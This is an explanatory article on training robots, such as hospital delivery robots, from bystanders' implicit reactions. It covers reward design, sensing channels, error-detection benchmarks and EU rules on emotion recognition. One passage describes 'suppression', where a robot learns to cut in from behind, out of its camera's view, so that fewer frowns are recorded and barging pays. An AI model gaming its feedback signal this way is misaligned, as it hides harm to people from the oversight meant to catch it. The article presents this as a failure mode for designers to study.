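# Training embodied agents on people's reactions: bystander responses and other implicit social signals as feedback

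## What it means to learn from people's reactions

Engineers usually teach a robot by programming it, showing it what to do, or having people score what it does. A robot that works among people can also learn from the frowns, laughter, sidesteps and interruptions it causes anyway while doing its job. Software records these reactions, uses them to estimate how well the robot is doing, and adjusts the robot's behaviour. The idea draws on robotics, psychology and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error.

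Delivery robots now carry specimens, medication, linen and meals in many hospitals, although somebody still has to load them, receive the delivery and clean the cart (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026, *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*). One such robot might be taking blood samples to the laboratory along a corridor at a busy hour. Nobody rates its performance, but a porter frowns when it cuts in front of the bed he is pushing, two students laugh as it hesitates in front of a mop bucket, a visitor steps aside, and a nurse reaches for the stop button. Each of these is a reaction, meaning any observable response to what the agent does, in face, voice, gaze, body or action.

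### Feedback that nobody means to give

Explicit feedback is a judgement that someone gives on purpose to teach the agent, such as a rating, a choice between two ways of doing the job, or a press on a button marked "good job". Implicit feedback is behaviour that carries information about the agent's performance but isn't intended to teach it. The porter's frown is implicit feedback. So is the nurse's deliberate press on the stop button, because she wants the robot to stop and would press the button even if the robot couldn't learn. Kate Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale University, gives a subtler example in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025). A person who sets aside an object that the robot has just handed over has implied that it was the wrong object for that moment.

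*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, classifies feedback as explicit or implicit mainly by its form rather than by the person's intention, which it treats as a separate dimension. Input from a button or a slider is explicit because software can use its value directly, while a gesture or a spoken complaint is implicit because software must first interpret it, even if the person means to teach. Intention still matters when comparing results, because a person who is trying to teach is likely to exaggerate and repeat herself until the robot learns, and a person who is merely annoyed is not.

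Most methods for learning from feedback also assume a user, someone who has chosen to work with the robot. The people in a corridor are mostly bystanders, who are near the agent but have not chosen to interact with it. Researchers often call them "incidentally copresent persons". *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a field study with a robot resembling a sidewalk delivery robot, uses the term for people with no prior intention of engaging with the robot. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) points out that some robots, especially those that clean or deliver, may mostly meet such people.

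The same person can be both a user and a bystander. The nurse is a user when she loads the sample drawer, and a bystander ten minutes later when the robot comes up behind her. People want different things from the robot in each role. A visitor on crutches has no stake in the samples and wants room, while the laboratory staff waiting for them want them soon, so a robot that learned only from the staff's reactions would learn to hurry.

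### Why designers want it, and what it lacks

One reason to learn from reactions is that busy people give little explicit feedback. In the AIhub interview, Candon describes a study in which people played a version of Space Invaders alongside a small humanoid robot and could praise or criticise its help during the game. They gave little feedback because they were concentrating on playing. A porter steering a bed has no more attention to spare than they did. People react without being reminded to, and they keep reacting after deployment, when it is no longer anyone's job to rate the robot.

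People's reactions can also come often. A robot that learns only from whether the samples arrived gets one number at the end of the trip, and has to work out which of its many decisions led to it. Engineers call such a reward sparse. A dense reward arrives at every step or nearly every step, but writing a good one by hand is hard. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes an attempt to derive a dense reward from people's brain signals instead. In a simulation, a robot arm had to pick up objects and place them while avoiding obstacles. It learned clearly better from the decoded signals than from the sparse reward, and about as well as from a handmade dense one. A robot passing people in a corridor has no access to their brain signals, and the reactions it can record are cruder.

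People also notice failures that the robot's own sensors miss. In their overview of the field, *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI*, Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023) see the main opportunity in errors where "I don't recognize the error, but others do". For example, the robot's log may show an on-time delivery and no collision, even though the porter had to pull a bed to a stop.

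Robots that learn from people's reactions save them only the effort of teaching, though designers often say the process demands nothing of them. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026), a video study of cleaning robots at a large European airport, reviews earlier fieldwork in which people cleared space for robots, changed how they walked and, in Tallinn, helped delivery robots out of the snow. Researchers call this accommodation work. A visitor who steps aside for a robot in a corridor is doing a little of it, and the robot can learn from her reaction without extra effort from her only because she had to step aside anyway.

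Implicit feedback also tells the robot less. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, expect it to be typically less informative than explicit feedback over the same period. A frown, for example, leaves out details that explicit feedback can give.

Learning from people's reactions does not assume any intent to teach. Someone who means to teach has a reason to be clear and to respond whenever it matters, but a bystander does not. A system may treat silence as agreement, as Metz and colleagues note. That is defensible when a user is watching with a button within reach, but much less so among strangers, who may be silent because they never saw the robot. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study of delivery robots on crowded city streets, reports that very few pedestrians looked down at the roughly knee-high robot,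 and that it frequently ended up in near-collisions.

A frown has no fixed scale either. Even deliberate ratings lack one, as *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed with a virtual dog. Online participants trained the dog to reach a goal quickly while avoiding certain cells of a grid, and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers scripted the dog to behave badly, passably or well in the first two rounds, and passably for everyone in the third. All three groups saw the same first step in round three, but people who had trained a bad dog rated it 9.8 on average, compared with −18.3 after a passable dog and −10.8 after a good one. They seem to have been rating the change from what they had come to expect. If ratings on a slider with labelled points shift like this, frowns are unlikely to be more consistent, and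 people may smile at a robot just for slowing down if it has sped down the corridor all week.

A person who frowns near a robot may not be frowning about the robot. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a field study of reactions to robot errors, found that people also smiled and talked while the robot was working correctly, and that the cause could be the robot, a companion, a phone or a passer-by. About 52% of the 732 sentences participants spoke concerned the robot or the task. Candon likes to show a clip of a player who looks confused and upset just after losing her first life in a game, a look that viewers could easily mistake for a judgment of her robot partner.

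In Metz and colleagues' formulation, sensor measurements *m* can be used for training only after a function φ translates them into a pair, φ(*m*) = (*T*, *r*), where *T* is the piece of behaviour the feedback concerns and *r* is a value for how good that behaviour was. When a user clicks "bad" under a recorded clip, the clip gives *T* and the click gives *r*, so φ is almost trivial. For a frown in a corridor, φ has to be a statistical model because both *T* and *r* must be estimated.

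### Reward, return and a trip down the corridor

Reinforcement learning takes over from there. The agent tries actions, receives a number after each, and shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers, without anyone telling it which action was right. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. The reward is the number it receives at each step, and the return is the sum of those rewards over time, which training tries to raise. (Formulas for the return usually count later rewards for slightly less. Over a one-minute trip the discount hardly matters.)

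In a made-up example, the corridor robot gains 10 points for a delivery, loses 1 point for every ten seconds the trip takes, and loses 3 points whenever its software registers a negative reaction. A brisk policy takes 40 seconds per trip and cuts in front of two people, while a patient policy takes 60 seconds and cuts in front of nobody. If the software registers no reactions, the brisk policy scores higher, with 10 − 4 = 6 points against 10 − 6 = 4. If both people frown and the software registers both frowns, the brisk policy's score falls to 6 − 6 = 0, and training moves the robot towards the patient policy.

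The software will miss some reactions. Let *p* be the probability that cutting in on someone leads to a registered negative reaction. The brisk policy then earns 6 − 6*p* on average, so the patient policy scores higher only if *p* is above 1/3. False alarms raise that threshold. Suppose the software wrongly registers an average of *f* negative reactions every ten seconds, for example from people scowling at their phones. The patient robot spends longer in the corridor, so it loses 18*f* points a trip to false alarms, while the brisk one loses 12*f*. The patient policy now scores higher only if *p* is above 1/3 + *f*. One false alarm a minute (*f* = 1/6) raises the threshold from 1/3 to 1/2.

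### From the event to the lesson

In their overview, Bremers and colleagues divide the process into three stages: a failure, a human reaction, and a prediction by the robot. Building or judging a system requires a finer division, because *p* depends on everything that happens between those stages.

1. An event happens. The robot turns across the path of the porter's bed.
2. The person sees some of it. The porter is looking over the mattress and catches the end of the turn.
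3. He thinks something of it, perhaps that the robot is a menace, perhaps that he should have swung wider.
4. He shows something: a frown, a mutter, a hard stop.
5. A sensor records part of what he shows. The camera faces forward, and by now the porter is off to one side.
6. Software infers what he was reacting to and how bad it was.
7. The agent learns, which is to say that training changes its policy.

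Five transitions lie between the event and the inference. If each has a 0.8 chance of holding, given that the one before it held, *p* is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328. This is just under a third, so the system would still teach the robot to barge, even though no part of it is obviously bad.

Real failures are less evenly spread. The pedestrians who never looked down had no chance to form an opinion. People who do see the same thing may judge it differently. Zeng and colleagues showed 345 people in Germany and Japan a picture of a cleaning robot with a description of an encounter. On seven-point scales, the Japanese participants reported more fear (2.77 against 2.21) and more physical threat (3.27 against 2.52). These were answers about a picture rather than reactions to a robot in a corridor, but hospital staff differ too. Siwek and Świetlicka cite earlier fieldwork by Mutlu and Forlizzi in which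 one hospital unit welcomed a delivery robot and another resented it, depending on workload and on the interruptions it caused.

People's visible reactions also vary. In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (Bremers, Parreira and colleagues, 2023), webcams filmed 54 people while they watched 46 short videos, most of which showed a person or a machine failing at something. Some viewers laughed where others looked worried, and some never reacted at all. When a failure was easy to foresee, the reaction could begin before it happened. Usable recordings were also hard to get, even though participants were sitting at their own computers. The researchers recruited 109 people but excluded 55, either because they responded to too few videos or because poor video, light or posture spoiled the recording.

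Even a robot that reads a face correctly can link the reaction to the wrong action. MacGlashan and colleagues report that deliberate human feedback usually arrives about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it went through some 6 to 24 decisions before the feedback on any one of them arrived. At 54 metres a minute, the speed that Siwek and Świetlicka assume for hospital robots, a robot covers 18 to 72 centimetres during that delay and may already have finished the turn that annoyed a porter.

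The agent's own behaviour influences several of these links. In textbook reinforcement learning, by contrast, the rule that produces the reward normally stays the same while the agent learns. Brown and colleagues discuss robots that stop suddenly and make the people around them stop too, so that nobody knows who should go first. A camera would record people hesitating because the robot had braked.

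Scheduling can affect how people react to a robot, even before it moves. Siwek and Świetlicka simulated robot dispatch using 33,079 transport requests recorded at a university hospital. One dispatch rule was designed to reduce lateness and used forecasts of how much staff help each trip would need. It started 46% of its robot missions when no transporter (the staff who carry items and help the robots) was idle, compared with 18% under random assignment. If a robot keeps arriving when everyone is busy, people will probably frown at it for reasons that have little to do with how it drives.

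Training also shifts people's expectations, as the dog experiment suggests, and MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers tend to give less feedback as learning goes on, whether because the agent has improved or because they are tired. If the robot records fewer frowns in the corridor, it may be driving better, or people may have stopped bothering to react. It may also be cutting in from behind, where its camera catches fewer faces, a failure called suppression. With *p* down to a quarter, the brisk policy earns 4.5 points a trip, while the patient one still earns 4.

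## Choosing which reactions to record

A robot can't learn from a reaction its sensors don't pick up, so the choice of sensors limits *p*, the chance that cutting in on someone leads to a registered negative reaction. It also affects *f*, the rate of false alarms. In the made-up corridor example, the robot lost 3 points for each registered reaction, and the patient policy did better if *p* was above 1/3 + *f*. With a penalty of *c* points, the condition becomes *p* > 1/*c* + *f*, so a designer can make up for a rare reaction by raising the penalty above 1/(*p* − *f*). If *f* is as high as *p*, no penalty is large enough. A reaction that few people show can still be worth recording if people seldom show it when the robot has done nothing wrong.

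### The coffee robot

Maia Stiber, Sameer Khan, Russell Taylor and Chien-Ming Huang looked at both sides of this in *Signal or 'Noise'*. They put a robot arm in a university hallway, where it made coffee for anyone who ordered on a touch screen. It ran for about three weeks, six hours at a time, and the researchers came by only to restock it. They programmed four errors to occur at random, at most one per cup: the robot left out the capsule, left out the cup, didn't press the brew button, or failed to pick up the finished coffee. It then corrected the error itself, so customers got the drink they had paid for. The robot also made unplanned errors, which it did not correct.

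The recordings total 211 minutes and cover 39 visits by 49 people, or about five and a half minutes a visit. People came alone on 26 visits and in groups of two to seven on the other 13. The robot made 43 errors, spread over 25 of the visits. Two coders noted from the video what people did in response to each error and, separately, what they did during the rest of the visit. People reacted visibly to 42 of the 43 errors (97.67%), but in very different ways.

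| What people did | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 visits, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Physically helped the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Looked shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimaced | 21% | 0% |
| Froze | 14% | 0% |
| Smiled | 60% | 62% |
| Laughed | 35% | 33% |
| Leaned in | 47% | 41% |
| Gestured with their hands | 30% | 38% |
| Looked away | 23% | 56% |
| Filmed the robot | 7% | 44% |

The most common reactions are poor signs of an error because they don't distinguish errors well from other events. Grimaces, shocked faces, freezing and physical help are better signs, but each occurred in fewer than half of the errors. At these rates, a robot that registered every grimace and nothing else would have a *p* of about 0.21, and the penalty in the corridor example would have to rise from 3 points to nearly 5.

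The two columns can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The first gives the share of errors that drew a smile, and the second gives the share of whole visits in which somebody smiled at any point outside an error. An initial reaction to an error lasted 9.48 seconds on average, while people had minutes to smile at something else, so they probably smiled more per minute around errors than the 60% and 62% figures suggest. The same difference makes the zeros stronger evidence, because the coders found no grimace outside an error in roughly three hours of video.

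These counts are small, though. The 21% for grimacing represents nine errors, and one expressive customer could account for several of them, since 13 visits contained more than one error. Even if the visits were independent, zero in 39 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. A much lower rate would cause trouble in a corridor. The delivery robot might pass 200 people a day and cut in on ten of them. If 21% of those ten grimace, that is about two grimaces a day, and if only 1% of the other 190 grimace for unrelated reasons, that is about two more. The coders also knew when an error had happened, which may have influenced how they described faces. The published figures also contain a mistake, since they put talk to group members at 51% of errors but talk of any kind at 49%.

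People took 18.81 seconds on average to react visibly after an error could first have been noticed, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds. Because delays can't be negative, this wide a spread means that a few very late reactions raised the average and most people reacted sooner. People discovered some errors only at the end, when the cup turned out to contain hot water. A delivery robot moving at 54 metres a minute covers about 17 metres in 18.81 seconds. A porter whose bed it cuts off will notice much faster, but a nurse may discover only at the far end of the corridor that it has left a sample behind.

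Whether people were alone or in a group affected their reactions more than anything else in the study. Every member of a group reacted to the errors, but not everyone who was alone did. After about 96% of the errors in front of groups, somebody said more than that an error had occurred, such as "I think it didn't press hard enough". For people alone, the figure was 15%. Groups spoke an average of 68.6 sentences per visit, compared with 3.07 for people alone. (These averages match the study's total of 732 sentences only if visits without errors are excluded.) But groups produced more irrelevant sentences than informative ones, at 4.18 and 2.81 per minute. People alone said little, but it was mostly informative, with 0.10 irrelevant and 0.20 informative sentences per minute. A microphone in a corridor would therefore record a lot of speech from groups, most of it irrelevant, and almost none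 from people alone.

Seven people came back, between one and seven times. Five of them stopped filming the robot, and three started walking off, looking at their phones or reading the consent form while it worked. Three reacted when a step that had failed on an earlier visit succeeded, one of them with a smile and a thumbs up. Seven people are too few for firm percentages, but hospital staff who meet the same robot every day are in a similar position to these returning visitors. A designer who chooses sensors based on the first week's reactions will probably overestimate how visibly staff react later. Repeated errors within a single visit, by contrast, more often led people to help the robot (nine of the 13 visits with more than one error) than to disengage (six).

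All these people were users who had ordered a drink, stood facing the robot for several minutes and had a reason to care what it did next. The 98% is therefore closer to an upper limit for bystanders than to an estimate.

### What each channel needs

People usually react first with their **faces**. Bremers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people raised their eyebrows before they spoke, and reacted faster to more severe errors. Software commonly breaks facial expressions down into action units, which are small standard movements of the facial muscles, such as lowering the brow. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), Stiber, Taylor and Huang investigated whether action units could reveal a non-humanoid robot's unexpected errors.

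To record facial expressions, the camera has to face the person, in decent light and at about head height. The coffee robot's camera met these conditions, but phones still often hid people's faces. A knee-high delivery robot would mostly film chins, many of them covered by surgical masks. Bremers and colleagues also point out that a facial movement may only be a response to bright light or the start of a yawn. They advise correlating expressions with failures without inferring an inner meaning from them.

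**Speech and laughter** can be recorded from any camera angle, but only with a nearby microphone and in a quiet enough room. In *Human strategies for correcting `human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), participants interacting with a laundry sorter called Laundrobot produced more speech of every type when it made errors, along with laughter and small words such as "oh" and "ok". Language is a practical obstacle. Nine of the coffee robot's 39 visits included speech in a language other than English, and Stiber and colleagues dropped the audio of one because they could not transcribe it.

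Bremers and colleagues review research that found people talk more when a robot breaks a social norm than when it has a technical fault. Speech is therefore a suitable signal for a robot whose main mistake is cutting in front of people. The same research found that people smile, nod and shake their heads less when nobody else is present, so a robot on night rounds will probably get few of these reactions, even when it drives badly.

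**Gaze** is better evidence of attention than of approval. The laundry study cites earlier work by Cahya and colleagues, in which people shifted their gaze more often and for longer when a robot made errors. In the coffee study, however, people looked away far more when there was no error than during one, mostly because somebody was walking past. Gaze is more useful for working out whether a silent bystander had the robot in view. From a few metres away, an ordinary camera can estimate which way a head is turned, but tracking the eyes requires a closer view or special glasses.

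**Posture and distance** are the easiest reactions to record in a corridor. A depth camera or laser scanner can record people from behind and in the dark, and many mobile robots already carry one for navigation. Almost everyone in the robot's path has to react, even people who never look at it, and they do so during the encounter. But people also step aside for a robot that is driving well. Customers of the coffee robot walked away at 7% of errors and in 10% of visits outside errors, so leaving was weak evidence of an error, whereas freezing occurred only at errors. Head and shoulder movements may be more informative. Bremers and colleagues list a system built by Trung and colleagues that used them to distinguish violations of social norms from technical failures.

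**Physical help** comes late but is a clear signal. A touch sensor can detect someone pushing or lifting the robot, and a camera can detect someone moving the mop bucket out of its way. Such help also shows what the robot was unable to do. But it comes mainly from people with a stake in the outcome, and a customer waiting for coffee has a bigger stake than a passing visitor. Helpers also make mistakes. Some of the coffee robot's errors happened because a customer had done part of the job incorrectly. The robot could not recognise the help, so the customer blamed the robot.

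**Brain signals** are the fastest. The brain's response to an error typically shows up in scalp recordings within about half a second, before the person has said or done anything, and a simulated robot arm has learned from such signals. But bystanders don't wear electrodes. Measurements from the rest of the body have the same limitation. Bremers and colleagues describe a system that detected frustration from skin conductance, blood pressure and mouse clicks while people played a game with deliberate delays. A few volunteers could wear sensors like these during a trial to check what the cameras miss, but the sensors won't provide feedback from the public.

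No single channel captures everyone's reactions. The laundry study cites an experiment with a grocery-unpacking robot in which no two participants reacted the same way to the same error. Recording several channels helps, but it also produces more false alarms unless the system records what was happening at the time. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) points out that social signals without context can be ambiguous and lead to false positives. The easiest context to record is the robot's own log of its location and actions, timestamped with the same clock as the cameras.

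### Asking people who are only passing

If a channel requires consent, it records only people who agree, so consent affects the data as well as the ethics. Stiber and colleagues taped off the floor around the coffee robot and put up signs beside the area and on the hallway doors explaining what they were recording. Stepping over the tape signalled willingness to appear on video. Customers then gave explicit consent on the touch screen before ordering, and the researchers kept only the recordings of people who had filled in a consent form. The camera that detected arrivals stored no video. When customers chatted with passers-by, the researchers left out the passers-by's words and analysed only the participants.

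All of this works because customers walk up to a stationary machine and need to touch its screen anyway. A delivery robot moves around, so there is no fixed area of floor to tape off. It could stop and ask each visitor, but that would delay her more than most of its driving errors do, and the robot would then record her reaction to being asked. Asking afterwards is no easier, since few of the coffee robot's customers answered the emailed survey, even though they had given their addresses.

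Leaving out everyone who hasn't agreed to be recorded also creates a gap in the data. People started more than 47 interactions with the coffee robot, but the analysis covers only the 39 that led to an order. The people who didn't order may have disliked the look of the robot, the cameras, or the coffee. In a corridor, a visitor who strongly dislikes the robot has reason both to frown at it and to refuse to be filmed. A system trained only on volunteers would therefore learn mostly from people who are comfortable with the robot.

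Hospital staff are easier to ask for consent, because the hospital can approach them in advance and show them what the cameras record. But they may find it hard to refuse their employer, and software that interprets their faces raises legal questions beyond consent.

### What EU law allows

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as any AI system meant to infer what people feel or intend from biometric data, such as their face, voice or way of walking. The Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton explains. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Marassi (2025) in *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

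Elsewhere the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, with a long list of duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed those duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. The regulation left the ban in place and added new prohibitions to the same article of the Act. These took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator. But according to the recitals, they respond to AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material.

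Since 2 August 2026, an organisation that uses emotion recognition has had to tell everyone exposed to it. In its guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) says that this includes children, and that the information must be clear, accessible to people with disabilities, and provided no later than their first exposure. The duty also covers systems that analyse people later, so a hospital can't avoid it by filming in the corridor and running the software overnight. The Commission gives as one example a visible notice at every entrance to an exhibition room. A hospital could put similar notices at the doors to a corridor, because people may not see a label on the robot until its camera has filmed them. A notice does not make the system lawful, and data protection law also applies.

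The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish detecting an expression from inferring an emotion from it. Counting how often a broadcaster's newsreaders smile is not emotion recognition, but using a smile, a frown or a raised voice to infer an emotion is. The draft interprets "emotion" broadly, gives satisfaction as an example, and warns against avoiding the rules by referring to "attitudes" instead. Approval of a robot is hard to distinguish from satisfaction with it, so a system that estimates approval from faces very probably falls under the rules on emotion recognition.

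A robot that subtracts 3 points for each frown probably counts as emotion recognition even if it never labels anyone as annoyed, because the designer penalises frowns only as signs of displeasure. The Commission's draft guidelines classify a very similar system as high-risk. That system tracks players' faces, posture and gaze to measure their reactions to a game, so that the developer can improve it. Working with crowds or anonymous faces doesn't avoid the problem, since the draft also treats gauging the mood of a concert audience as emotion recognition and considers it irrelevant whether call-centre software identifies the customer. The guidelines are not binding, and this part was still a draft in May. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide.

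The hospital corridor is a workplace for the porter and the nurse, so inferring their approval from their faces probably falls under the ban. The safety exception might cover a system that exists to prevent collisions, but applying it to a system that teaches a robot to be less irritating would be hard to justify. Visitors are probably in the same position as the callers in the Commission's call-centre example, where reading customers' emotions is high-risk but not prohibited. This distinction is of little practical use when a camera films staff and visitors in the same frame.

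Recording bodies instead of faces is not necessarily safer in law. The draft also treats it as emotion recognition when a police camera flags an "aggressive posture" from gait and movement. The classification depends on whether the software infers a state of mind from biometric data, and Stevens & Bolton note that inferring emotions from other kinds of data is not prohibited. A log of who pressed the stop button, or of how often somebody had to move an obstacle, needs no biometric data. The robot can also register that the porter's bed stopped half a metre in front of it without guessing what he felt. A designer can attach the penalty to the halt itself, which makes the system much easier to defend but no longer distinguishes a porter who minded from one who didn't.

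## Detecting a reaction and finding what caused it

After a robot records the people around it, software must determine whether someone reacted and whether the robot caused the reaction. Most published detectors combine these tasks by predicting directly from a face or voice whether an error occurred. A low score can therefore mean that the software missed the reaction, attributed it to the wrong cause, or had no reaction to detect.

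### From recording to alarm

The software first turns video and sound into numbers. It can pass the pixels straight to a neural network, or it can extract features, which are measurements such as how far the brows are lowered, which way the head is turned or how loud the voice is. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) released 581 features from recordings of 42 people talking to a social robot or a voice assistant. Most of these features are a numerical summary of the words spoken. Using features leaves out many irrelevant details that a model might otherwise learn from, such as the wallpaper or the person's shirt, but any mistakes made by the program that extracts the features remain in the data.

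A single frame rarely shows whether someone is grimacing or about to sneeze, so most systems classify a sliding window of a few seconds. Cao and colleagues used three-second windows and moved them forward half a second at a time. A longer window contains more evidence, but it delays detection and makes it harder to tell when the reaction began.

A classifier then gives each window a score, and the system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also produces more false alarms. The classifier can be simple. Cao and colleagues tried several kinds, including neural networks, and got the best results from a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees.

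Finally, the system compares the time of the alarm with the robot's log to find the action the person reacted to. Many benchmarks don't include this step because participants watch one short video at a time, and the researchers already know what happened in it.

### BADNet and people it has never seen

The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) dataset is one example. It contains 2,452 clips of people's faces, filmed by webcam as 54 people watched 46 short videos, 40 of which showed a failure. Bremers and colleagues used the clips to train BADNet, a neural network small enough to fit on a floppy disk. It predicts from one raw video frame at a time whether a failure has occurred.

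To train it, they needed a label for every frame, but a viewer's "reaction to failure" has no obvious start or end. They tried three ways of labelling and scored each with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of errors caught). They calculated F1 separately for "failure" and "no failure" and took the mean, which is called macro F1.

| Labelling method | Frames labelled as reactions | Frames labelled as neutral | F1, same people in training and test | Result on unseen people |
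|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Those where two researchers saw a reaction (12 people) | The rest of the same clips | 95.3% | No better than chance |
| Failure against control | All those from 6 failure videos | All those from 6 videos without a failure | 95.0% | 63.65% on average |
| Time of failure | 60 from after the failure | 60 from before it | 89.9% | No better than chance |

The last column gives results from an unseen-person test, in which nobody in the test data appears in the training data. Bremers and colleagues held out one randomly chosen participant for testing and trained on the others, and did this for four people. This is the relevant test for a corridor, where the robot has never encountered most of the visitors.

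The high scores come from tests that held back a quarter of the data but had the same people in the training and test sets. Labelling by time of failure used 120 frames from each clip, and clips lasted 18.5 seconds on average, so there was about one frame every 0.15 seconds. If frames from one clip ended up in both sets, almost every test frame had a near-copy in the training data, usually with the same label. A network can then score well by matching the face, background and posture to a moment it has already seen, which doesn't teach it what a reaction looks like or help it with a new person. Labelling failure against control makes this matching even easier, because every frame of a clip has the same label and the network only has to recognise the clip.

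Part of the gap may reflect more useful knowledge of how each person normally looks. Some people look stern when nothing is wrong, so a model that has seen someone's resting face can better judge that person's frown. A robot that meets the same porter every day could legitimately use this knowledge, but a random split can't show how much of the score it accounts for.

The failure of the hand-labelled version is the most discouraging, because that model only had to recognise reactions that two researchers could see, not work out what caused them. It learned from 11 of the 12 people, which is probably too few.

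Even the 64% is weak evidence. The best result was 85.7%, and if that came from one of the four people left out of training, the other three averaged about 56%. The network was also tested on the same 12 videos it was trained on, though with new people. It may partly have been recognising the video, because a bright explosion lights up every viewer's face in much the same way.

A builder should therefore test the model on situations, as well as people, that were not in its training data. The order of events matters too, because people's reactions change as a robot keeps failing. In one test, *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) trains a model on people's reactions to a robot's first error and tests it on their reactions to the second and third.

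### The ERR@HRI challenges

ERR@HRI is a series of competitions in detecting robot errors from people's reactions, in which models are tested on people who were not in the training set. Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024), in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, used recordings of 23 employees doing well-being exercises with a robot coach at their workplace. Their baseline model, which competitors had to beat, detected the robot's mistakes with 71% accuracy. But a program that never reported a mistake would have been 83% accurate, because mistakes took up only 17% of the test recordings. The baseline's macro F1 was 0.54. Accepting predictions that were one sample early or late raised it by less than 0.002, so slightly bad timing does not explain the low score. Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster, who entered the competition, said their main difficulties were the small dataset, the uneven labels and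 the coarse annotation.

*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) returned to the BAD dataset and released raw video of 45 of the participants, 36 for training and nine for testing. Competitors could use windows of at most two seconds, and a majority vote among the windows decided each clip's label. The organisers trained a new version of BADNet as the baseline, and it reached a macro F1 of 0.502.

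That score combines an F1 of 0.892 for clips of people watching a failure with an F1 of 0.113 for clips of people watching a control video, in which nothing went wrong. Together with the other published scores, these figures imply that the model classified 259 of the 283 failure clips correctly but only four of the 43 control clips, because it labelled nearly every clip "failure". A program that always answered "failure" would have scored 0.465.

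Nine teams signed up and three submitted valid models, each of which beat the baseline in at least one track. Parreira and colleagues did not publish the teams' scores or a ranking, so the competition shows that 0.502 can be improved on but not by how much.

### A camera under the chin

A better view of the face might help. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) fitted 30 volunteers with a neckband whose two infrared cameras film the chin and cheeks from below, and obtained usable data from 25. Each volunteer first spent about five minutes copying expressions in front of a phone, to train software to reconstruct the whole face from the view underneath. The volunteers then watched 30 videos while the neckband and an ordinary camera recorded them. Ten videos showed a robot failing, 10 showed a person failing and 10 showed no failure.

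In the unseen-person test, the best model using the neckband data was right 65.8% of the time. The best model using facial features from the ordinary camera was right 60.6% of the time, and one using that camera's raw frames 51.5%. About 58% of the data came from videos without a failure, so always answering "no failure" would have been more accurate than the raw-frame model and nearly as accurate as the facial-feature model. The researchers used test accuracy to choose between models, which probably makes all of these figures a little too high. The comparison doesn't prove that features are better than pixels, because the feature models received a sequence of moments while the pixel models classified each frame separately.

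The second kind of test trained a separate model for each volunteer on 5% of that person's data, about 15 seconds, and tested it on most of the rest. Accuracy rose to 84.7% with the neckband and 78.8% with the ordinary camera's features. These scores are weak evidence that a short calibration session would be enough, because the researchers drew the 15 seconds at random from the whole session. The training data therefore probably included a little of most of the 30 clips used in testing, and all the data used from any one clip had the same label. This kind of overlap between training and test data also inflated BADNet's scores. A fairer test would calibrate the model on reactions from one day and test it on reactions from the next.

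A hospital could try this with staff who agree to it, but a visitor walks past in a few seconds, and the robot will have no earlier data on her. Seeing faces from below is also not enough for a knee-high robot to use the neckband's method. The neckband's cameras sit right beneath the face and have their own light source, yet they are still very sensitive to changes in lighting.

### When errors are rare

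Even a detector that works well on strangers will raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare enough. Suppose 5% of windows contain an error, and the detector flags 90% of those (90% sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (90% specificity). Out of 1,000 windows, 50 contain an error and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 windows without one. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32%, are correct.

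For sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and a share π of windows with errors, the share of correct alarms is

*s*π / (*s*π + (1 − *c*)(1 − π)).

In the example, raising the sensitivity to 100% improves the result only to 34%, while raising the specificity to 99% improves it to 83%. When errors are rare, removing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few errors.

In the made-up corridor example, the patient policy scores higher only if *p* is above 1/3 + *f*. A detector with 90% specificity that judges a fresh three-second window each time produces about one false alarm every 30 seconds, so *f* is about 1/3 and *p* has to exceed 2/3. If the detector catches 90% of visible reactions, then about 74% of the people whom the robot cuts off must react visibly before training favours patience. With 99% specificity, 41% would be enough. (Real false alarms come in clusters. Someone who laughs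 at her phone for nine seconds sets off three windows in a row, and counting them as one event brings *f* down.)

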